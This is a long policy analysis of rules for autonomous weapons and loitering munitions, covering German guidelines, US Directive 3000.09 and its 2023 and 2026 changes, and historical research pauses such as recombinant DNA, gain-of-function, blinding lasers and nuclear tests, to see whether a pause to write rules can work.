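The debate over armed drones changed the rules for their use. The ministry wrote its principles during the 2020 consultation, and the requirement to keep the pilot in the area of operations, for instance, meets an objection that opponents had raised for years. Without the condition in the coalition agreements, the ministry would have had less reason to consult anyone. The SPD's refusal came after the principles were written, and the rules were much the same in 2022, after another sixteen months that made up the longest part of the wait. Those months seem to have changed the SPD, which had been split in 2020 but voted for the drones in government. The decision has held since.

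Almost none of this carried over to the loitering munitions. A rule about where the pilot sits doesn't help with a weapon that may have no pilot after launch. The drone principles were also written for missions abroad, each with a parliamentary mandate, while the munitions are for defending NATO territory against an invasion. The lawyers had set aside automatic weapons in 2020 because they had been asked about steered ones. Germany held no comparable public debate before it ordered the munitions.

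The ministry could still settle the open question without delaying the purchase by years. The brigade in Lithuania is due to receive its first munitions in 2027. The ministry could accept them with the ability to search for and attack a new target after the link has failed disabled, but keep terminal guidance for targets that an operator has already chosen. It could then allow the disabled function for particular areas and types of target once it had published test results and said who must decide what. This would resemble the mode restriction that the RAF's rules of engagement placed on Brimstone, except that the ministry would state which question had to be answered before the restriction ended.

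## How does the United States decide which autonomous weapons may be used?

The American rules are older than Germany's guidelines and much more detailed about procedure, but they too leave open whether a person must look at a target before a munition strikes it. The main one, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, has required approval since November 2012. Senior officials may approve any weapon that meets its general standards on testing, training and law. How strictly the directive limits autonomous weapons therefore depends on the people who apply it, and in 2026 their superiors have been pressing for speed.

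### Which weapons need senior approval

The current version of Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023, bases its approval rules on how the military intends to use a weapon. A weapon that the directive covers needs senior approval unless it belongs to an exempt class. Weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. So are weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle under human supervision and fire at objects such as missiles and drones, but not at people. Systems such as jammers, which use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, are also exempt.

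| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munition that strikes only the tank its operator picked | No | It has no autonomous mode |
| The same munition with a mode for finding its own tanks | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while the crew watches | No | Supervised defence against objects |
| Gun that fires by itself at people approaching a base | Yes | Its targets are people |
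| Drone that picks out enemy radars and jams them | No | Non-lethal force against equipment |
| Software that ranks targets for a commander | Outside the directive | It is not a weapon system |

A munition programmed to attack any tank of a certain model also needs approval, because the Defense Department does not count a type of target as a specific target group.

The last row leaves out a lot, including Project Maven, the software that reportedly helped American analysts find targets in Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system, which would probably bring such software under the directive. The rules bind only the Defense Department, so they do not cover the CIA's armed drones.

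The service that wants a weapon seems to make the first decision about whether it is exempt. The directive calls for a written record of that decision, and a working group from several Pentagon offices will advise the service if asked. Human Rights Watch asked the department in 2023 to clarify who is responsible for the decision. If a service wrongly judges a weapon exempt, the three reviewers may never see it.

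### What the reviewers check

Suppose the US Army wants a munition that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds. Before formal development, the Army needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. It needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. If the Army bought a finished munition from a company, it would seem to need only the approval for fielding.

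Formal development begins only after engineers have reduced the main technical risks and finished a preliminary design, so a laboratory can fly a prototype before any of the three officials has considered it. Even so, requiring their approval before formal development partly addresses Anderson and Waxman's worry that lawyers who arrive after the money is spent tend to look for justifications.

At that point the reviewers must verify, among other things, that:

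- The design leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the people who command and operate the munition use force.
- The munition will finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask an operator.
- The design and the planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets.
- The Army has plans for realistic tests, including against an enemy who tries to defeat the munition, and lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

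Before the Army can field the munition, tests must have assessed it under realistic conditions, and the Army must have the training and tactics its operators need to use it lawfully. The Army also needs a way to monitor changes in the munition's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. Lawyers must have finished a full review.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this process "incredibly rigorous". The list is demanding but contains no numbers. Testing only has to be sufficient given the harm a wrongful strike could do, so one set of reviewers could ask for 300 error-free trials and another could accept 30. The department defines minimising failures as reducing the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds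 for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

The phrase about human judgment is equally flexible. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper explaining that "appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons and situations. The phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who decides to launch the munition over a certain valley might meet this requirement even if no one sees the tank. In 2013 Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen weapons would be enough, and the 2023 text does not settle that question.

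### Waivers

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The department does not define the phrase, and the directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts.

A waiver removes the need to satisfy three senior officials before going ahead, but the general duty to test weapons remains. Under the 2012 version of the directive, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The department dropped that exception in 2023, which probably changes little, because a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover still requires each service to carry out legal reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

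### Moratorium or permission

The idea that the United States had imposed a moratorium comes from a list in the Department of Defense's 2012 directive. The list gave the uses that needed no special approval: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defensive weapons that do not target people, and non-lethal force against equipment. An autonomous weapon for attacking tanks was not on it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* treated weapons left off the list as prohibited for up to ten years. The ten-year limit came from a clause that would make the directive expire in November 2022 unless the department reissued, cancelled or certified it within five years.

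That clause was a routine administrative rule for Pentagon directives, not a ten-year period set aside to study the question. The department reissued the text in 2017 without substantive change. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could authorise a weapon that was not on the list. This was the ordinary route to approval, though Human Rights Watch called it a waiver of the prohibition.

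Other critics of autonomous weapons read the directive in the opposite way from the start. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read it as presuming that the United States would develop, deploy and use these weapons. An article reposted as the SASS Institute's *US killer robot policy* (2013) argued that many people had misread the policy as cautious, and some as a ten-year moratorium.

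Gubrud and the Congressional Research Service are right that the policy's wording prohibits nothing outright, but it could still have held weapons back in practice. In 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or any such weapon had received a waiver. A third possibility is that the services avoided designing weapons that would need the review, in which case the directive deterred them without any official refusing a weapon.

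### Approvals and refusals

Nobody outside the government seems to know of a weapon that the reviewers have approved or refused. An official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 would not discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson also declined to discuss them that September. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" in June. In March the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

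Members of Congress should know more than the public, because the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the secretary of defense to report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons. The public cannot tell whether the review tends to approve weapons or refuse them, so claims that the process is strict or a rubber stamp are guesses.

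### What the 2023 revision changed

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original policy, writes in *Noteworthy* that the 2023 text was the first major update since 2012. It kept the approval requirement and changed the details.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | A list of permitted uses; other weapons need approval | Autonomous weapons need approval; a list of exceptions |
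| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Needs approval | Exempt if the targets are objects |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Drone that picks new targets after losing its link | Needs approval, in an explicit rule | No separate rule |
| Legal review under a waiver | Stays mandatory | No explicit exception |

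The limit on area is an improvement for munitions that roam, and Human Rights Watch welcomed it. The missing rule on lost links is the point that troubled the German researchers. A munition that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it should still need approval, but the rules no longer spell out this case for engineers and lawyers.

Human Rights Watch objected that the newer phrase, "sufficient confidence", is weaker than "ensure". It is weaker, but it is also more accurate, because no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will behave as expected against an enemy who adapts. The group also worried that the revised definition of an "unintended engagement" would ignore civilian harm from strikes on the intended target. The definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which answers most of that concern.

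The department also removed several references to "control". An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

### The changes of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI memo to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", as KJZZ quotes it. The requirement for human judgment probably remains formal policy, although Human Rights Watch reads the memo as dropping it. In June the president ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, which he would hardly have done if the memo had replaced it. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also described the directive's 2023 text, with its clause on human judgment, as current. Officials may still give the requirement less weight if the department's strategy no longer mentions it.

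The April joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at, contrasts today's practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future systems in which AI does. According to NDTV, the doctrine's new chapter on the future adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm. It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and therefore calls for ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. The Pentagon has not released the doctrine, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

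A munition that chose its own targets would still need approval under the directive, because the doctrine does not authorise any weapon. But much of the work the doctrine describes, such as finding and ranking targets, could be done by software that is not a weapon system and so would not need senior review.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may well be current practice, but the directive does not require it. CSIS points out that the directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop".

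The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders an update to the directive and a yearly review of it. The update has to fit a general policy of faster adoption, including the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The same policy requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could keep the 2023 clause or rewrite it without disobeying the president.

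EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum's effect on weapons is harder to judge until the Pentagon publishes the updated directive. CSIS notes that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Yearly revision would help the rules keep up with the technology but also give officials regular chances to loosen them.

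### Whether the directive is still in force

The president's deadline for the update passed on 3 September. No replacement appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. Missing the deadline does not cancel that version, which can stand for up to ten years under the department's rules.

The Pentagon could have updated the directive without releasing the new version. The April doctrine stayed out of the news for about two months, and the June memorandum provides for a classified annex. However, the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain the reasons, so Congress would know about a secret revision if the Pentagon obeyed the law.

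### When the officials want speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI, KJZZ reports, and the officials who approve or waive autonomous weapons serve under him. The best evidence of what this does to approvals comes from a neighbouring field, weapons for shooting down drones. Many of these would be exempt from senior review as supervised defences, but they still need safety and legal checks. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to speed those up, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes in detail:

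- Lawyers should finish a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.
- Officials will issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office.

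Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed. The department said the September memo did not alter the rules on using these weapons.

Some of this is sensible, because repeating a safety review that another service has already done wastes time, and people at a base without a working defence may be killed by drones while they wait. But officials now have a personal reason to approve. Anyone who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to more senior officials, while ExecutiveGov's account mentions no such duty for those who approve.

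If the same habits spread to the directive, reviewers could complete every step without blocking a weapon by reading "sufficient", "appropriate" and "urgent" generously, and nobody outside would see them do it. Reviewers must also check that a weapon's AI fits the department's principles for responsible AI, but the division that helps teach staff about those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. On four of the ten AI projects it surveyed, officials said that the requirements were not aligned with the principles, which are guidance and not binding rules.

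Demand for approvals is also likely to grow. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to drive the rapid adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The Pentagon has also fought the AI company Anthropic over its refusal to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. At the UN talks in September, American and Russian delegates got a requirement for human verification of targets removed from a draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026).

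An approval requirement can still be useful under such pressure. It leaves a record of who signed, which investigators could use after a wrongful strike, and it forces someone to commission a legal review. But it cannot stop a weapon that the secretary wants. The strictest limit on Patriot after 2003 came from the Air Force, which did not own the batteries and whose pilots were at risk from them. None of the reviewers under Directive 3000.09 has that independence, and the secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote.

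### What Congress has done

Congress could put limits into law, where the secretary could not change them. So far it has mostly required reports on changes to the directive, on approvals and deployments, and on waivers. None of these requirements prevents the Pentagon from fielding a weapon.

In the summer of 2026 a Senate committee went further and put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also includes a proposal by Senators Mark Kelly (Democrat) and Tom Cotton (Republican) to make the Pentagon assess how AI affects its troops' skills, the problem Hawley found in Patriot crews. Otherwise the draft largely supports the Pentagon's plans to use more generative AI and AI agents.

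The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June, the day Trump signed his memorandum. Under it, the Pentagon would have to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. The Arms Control Association called final passage uncertain. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026) thought the proposals in Congress still left important gaps in protecting civilians.

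The elections of 3 November do not seem to have settled the matter. A week later FCNL, the Quaker lobby group that published *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), was still asking Congress to pass guardrails, and none of the proposed limits appears to have become law by early December. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December. Any bill it has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

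## What happened when other technologies were paused until guidelines were written?

There is no public sign that Germany or the United States has halted an autonomous weapon, written rules for it and then brought it back under them. Scientists and governments have tried this with other technologies. Biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and restarted them under guidelines. In 2014 the US government stopped paying for experiments that make dangerous viruses worse, then resumed in 2017 and stopped again in 2025. Two weapons cases ended differently. In 1995 the Pentagon dropped work on lasers that could blind people while states were agreeing to ban them, and a pause in nuclear testing collapsed in 1961.

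### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. Concern about it began with a molecule that combined the whole genome of SV40, a monkey virus, with three genes from the bacterium E. coli, according to the Nobel Prize website. SV40 can cause tumours in rodents, and E. coli lives in the human intestine. In 1973, after a conference where Stanley Cohen presented his work with E. coli, the co-chairs Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll wrote to the head of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, they warned that hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and passed on a request for a committee to recommend guidelines.

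The National Academy of Sciences turned to Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist whose laboratory had joined DNA from the virus SV40 to other DNA. He gathered a small group in April 1974, and Science published their letter on 26 July. They asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that they were judging potential risks, because there was little data on the actual ones.

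Berg's group also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee that would oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They wanted an international meeting early the following year.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. Still, a biologist would have gained little by ignoring the request unless they published the result.

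In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could restart if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. The safeguards included sealed laboratories for the more dangerous experiments and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment remained off limits. This agreement ended the moratorium after seven months. The NIH issued its guidelines sixteen months later, in June 1976, and laboratories worked under provisional rules until then.

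The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, though companies mostly followed them voluntarily. They came under commercial pressure early. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and in 1977 a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The NIH relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. But it did not propose replacing them until August 2026, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces administrative requirements for low-risk work (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

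### The virus research pause of 2014

In one kind of "gain-of-function" research, virologists alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, hoping to learn what a natural strain might become. In 2012 two groups published experiments that had made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread between ferrets through the air. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, the outcry led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, which flu researchers had originally announced for 60 days.

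On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause followed safety breaches with anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). Researchers could go on studying natural strains, and officials encouraged but did not require those who already had grants for the affected work to stop. The head of a funding agency could make an exception if the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

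On paper, this was the best designed of the pauses. A federal biosecurity advisory board would draft recommendations, the National Academies would hold a conference on them, and the government would then adopt a policy, which would end the pause. Officials allowed six months for the advice and three for the policy, and aimed to finish in under a year.

The US pause on funding for gain-of-function research began in October 2014 and lasted 38 months. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished its work in June 2016, after 20 months instead of the planned six. The government then took 18 months, instead of the planned three, to settle its policy. The health department published a six-page framework on 19 December 2017, and the NIH resumed funding the same day.

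The framework set eight criteria for a project, one of which was that no equally effective but safer method existed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that an applicant could always meet this criterion by asking whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, because only a dangerous experiment can answer that question for certain. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University wished that someone had checked whether the framework worked before the pause ended (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

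Later events suggest that they had reason to worry. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the health department's panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. The NIH chose which projects to send to the panel, much as an American armed service seems to decide first whether its own weapon needs senior review. Britschgi also says that the NIH kept funding work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, and that the panel never vetted it. NIH officials have maintained that this work fell outside the definitions.

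### The second pause, since 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave the president's science office 120 days to write a replacement policy and kept the suspension in place at least until that policy was finished. Its scope was much wider than in 2014. It covered any infectious agent or toxin and seven kinds of outcome, including resistance to treatment and a wider range of hosts, if the work could have "significant societal consequences".

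In June the NIH (2025) began suspending existing projects, and by late July it had stopped more than 40. The Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. An NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Some of the strongest critics of risky virus research were also unhappy. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Britschgi that the officers managing virology grants had failed to report their dangerous projects.

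The 2 September 2025 deadline passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, saw no practical reason for the delay. He told Britschgi that the arguments were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent board must review any project that might fall into that category, normally within 90 days, before it can be funded. The board must report publicly every year and can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work was not a concern. This partly fixes the weakness of the 2017 framework, under which the funder picked the cases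 for review.

The suspension of flagged life sciences projects has continued past the release of the policy that was supposed to end it. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will lift only when agencies have issued their own guidance and the review board exists. The board was due by 18 October and guidance for research institutions by 17 November, although another passage of the policy gives agencies until mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still described the projects as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

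Scientists disagree about the U.S. rules on risky pathogen research, which took 14 months to draft. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argues that shutting down some of the listed research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who wants tighter controls, finds the scope unclear and thinks agencies could apply the wording in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

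### Blinding lasers, 1995

By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could damage eyesight at a distance. The Red Cross had convened experts on the subject since 1989, and Human Rights Watch campaigned against the American programmes. The best known of these was the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that the US Army described as a way to find and disable enemy optics. Critics pointed out that someone is often looking through those optics, and that the laser could damage their eyes.

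On 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and backed negotiations for a ban. States met in Vienna later that month to review the CCW, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. On 13 October, 18 days into the conference, they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser system that month.

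This was a ban rather than a pause in the strict sense. Perry did not promise to reconsider it, and nobody wrote rules for using blinding lasers because their use was prohibited. Armies gave up little under the ban. They kept their rangefinders and target markers, and the protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect of using these. It forbids states to use or transfer blinding lasers, but not to make them. China accepted the protocol even though a Chinese company had been advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes at a range of kilometres.

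### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and alarm about testing grew around the world. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, while the United States and Britain kept testing. That summer, experts from the Western and Soviet blocs concluded that a network of about 180 stations could monitor compliance with a ban. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year while the three governments negotiated a treaty. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and all three countries stopped testing after the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November.

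The negotiators soon began arguing about underground explosions. Data from the last American tests suggested that small ones would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's soil. The moratorium made this argument harder to settle, because seismologists needed underground explosions to improve their methods. Heyns's proposed moratorium on autonomous weapons would also have made it harder to gather the evidence needed to settle the rules.

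Eisenhower's one-year moratorium on nuclear testing expired without a treaty. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, and the Soviet Union promised not to resume first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It exploded dozens more within weeks, which must have taken months of secret preparation. The United States resumed on 15 September. In March 1962, President Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

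### Comparing the cases

The virus research pauses had different scopes and endings, so they have separate rows.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Who wrote the rules | Length | Ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists' own worries | Two kinds of experiment | Asilomar meeting, then the NIH | 7 months (23 to the final guidelines) | Work resumed under guidelines |
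| Virus research, 2014 | Laboratory safety breaches | New US funding to enhance three kinds of virus | Advisory board, then the health department | 38 months | Funding resumed under case-by-case review |
| Virus research, 2025 | Covid-19 and distrust of earlier oversight | US funding to enhance any dangerous agent | White House science office | Over 17 months so far | Ban written, review of borderline work pending |
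| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Humanitarian campaign | US programmes | Treaty conference | No pause, programmes cancelled | Permanent ban on use and transfer |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Fallout | All test explosions by three states | Negotiators for the three states | 34 months | Soviet Union resumed testing |

Five features might explain why some of these pauses produced rules while others lapsed or became bans: a named rule-writer, a narrow scope, a deadline, a small group of actors and low military value. Each explanation fits at least one case poorly.

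Every pause, including the test moratorium, had someone assigned to write the rules, so that cannot explain the different outcomes. The NIH and the health department, unlike the Geneva negotiators, could finish without anyone else's consent. Blinding lasers fit this explanation worst, because a conference working by consensus produced the ban in under three weeks, though the largest military power had changed its position before the conference began. In the 2025 pause, the White House science office could act alone but still took 441 days instead of 120.

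The test moratorium is good evidence for keeping a pause narrow. In 1963 the three governments left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree how to check them, and they negotiated a ban on all other tests in less than two weeks. But the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus and still took longer to end than any of the others. A narrow scope seems to help more with limiting the damage from a pause than with ending it quickly. Unlike the 2014 pause, the broader one stopped work on tuberculosis.

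Deadlines were mostly missed. The meeting that Berg's group requested for early 1975 took place that February, but officials missed their target by more than two years in the pause that began in 2014 and by almost eleven months in the one that began in 2025. It was better to tie the end of a pause to the adoption of a policy, because delay then prolonged the pause instead of letting the work restart without rules. This protects the public, but the people waiting for the work to resume are harmed when officials are slow.

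The test moratorium involved only three governments, the smallest group in the table, yet it was the pause that lapsed. There were far more biologists, but they knew one another, published their results and mostly depended on a few public funders, which may matter more than the size of the group.

Military value is the most persuasive of the five. States gave up blinding lasers easily and nuclear tests only for a while. Recombinant DNA is an awkward case because it turned out to have a military use. While Western biologists argued about containment, Soviet leaders set up a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons, and neither the letter nor the guidelines restrained it. The moratorium worked among people who saw no military use for the technique, or at least were not working on one.

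### How much four cases can show

Four cases are too few to show which of these features matters. If a coin toss decided whether each case had a given feature, that feature would match the outcomes of all four cases by luck one time in 16. With five features, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28 percent. The chance of finding a good fit is higher when, as here, the features are chosen after reading the histories.

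The cases are also famous, which is partly why they come to mind. Pauses that lapsed after a few months, or that a company observed in private, leave little trace. Adding a single case can change the pattern. The United States stopped nuclear testing again in 1992, and that moratorium lasted more than 30 years, although the 1996 test ban treaty has never come into force. The military value of testing had fallen by 1992 because the Cold War was over and the weapons were mature, so the case can be made to fit the pattern, but such an explanation is easy to find after the fact.

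The cases support some weaker conclusions. A field can pause, write guidelines and resume work, as biologists did in under two years. Official timetables for this are unreliable. Written rules can do little if the organisation they restrict decides when they apply, which seems to have happened after 2017.

### Laboratories and wars

The main objection to applying these cases to autonomous weapons is that scientists who pause their work don't face an enemy. A biologist who waits loses time, and perhaps a discovery to a rival, but an army that waits may lose soldiers and ground, as in the wartime version of the invented example. Scientists also have to publish to benefit from their work, which tends to expose anyone who breaks a moratorium, while an army gains most from a capability it keeps secret. Among the pauses in the table, the nuclear test moratorium comes closest to an arms race, and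 it ended when one side unexpectedly resumed testing.

For Ukraine and Russia the objection seems decisive, and nothing in the history of biology suggests that either would stop. It is weaker for a country at peace. If the German ministry left one function of its loitering munitions disabled while it wrote rules, its position would be more like that of the NIH in 1975, because it would own what it was pausing and could write the rules without asking anyone. Peace alone is not enough to make a pause hold, since the Soviet Union was not at war when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

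If the suspended tuberculosis projects would have led to a treatment, the pause will also cause deaths, but nobody will be able to identify the people who died for lack of it. Political pressure to end a wartime pause is much stronger, even where the harm is no greater, because a general can name the soldiers who died without a weapon.

Pausing the use of a weapon is easier in one respect than pausing research, because trials of the weapon can continue. Stopping an experiment also stops people from learning from it, which is why Berg's group asked for separate studies of the hazards.

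The 2014 pause on virus research had an exception for public health and national security, and the 2026 policy allows a review within 30 days for work that is critical to national security or a response to a declared emergency. A defence ministry could not copy this wording, because every weapon is supposed to be critical to national security. Its exception would have to specify the emergency. A rule for Patriot, for example, could have specified incoming ballistic missiles.

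## What would the rules have to settle, and can states agree on them?

An officer about to launch an autonomous weapon needs to know which targets it may choose, how far and how long it may search, how many civilians may be nearby, and what happens if the situation changes after launch. Engineers need to know how much testing is enough, and investigators need records and someone to question. The ICRC has drafted some of these rules, and so has the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where CCW states discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

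### Permitted targets

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two limits that go beyond existing law. It would ban autonomous weapons that react to the presence of people or whose target profile represents a person, and it would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

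The law also lets armies attack ordinary objects that become military through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but has gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. A tank does not change in this way, so a target profile of a tank is much less likely to be out of date.

The ICRC supports the ban on targeting people partly because software would have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. This argument is hard to answer at present, because neither of the trials published in 2026 tested whether the software could recognise someone surrendering. The ICRC also expects that police forces and armed groups would acquire autonomous weapons once armies had them.

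The United States told the UN in 2024 that new bans could slow the development of "smart" weapons and leave armies using older ones that endanger civilians more. It added that states had for decades used weapons that select targets, including Patriot, "without legal controversy". Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, so a lack of legal controversy does not rule out such errors. The draft that delegates took into their final week in Geneva contained neither of the ICRC's limits, and the delegates do not seem to have added them.

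### Area, time and civilians

In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had provisional agreement on a list of ways to keep a weapon's effects under control. Its *Rolling text* (2025) mentions limits on types of target, duration, geographical area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, but gives no figures. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an ICRC delegate argued in the final week that states had no reason to dilute the list because it contained no figures.

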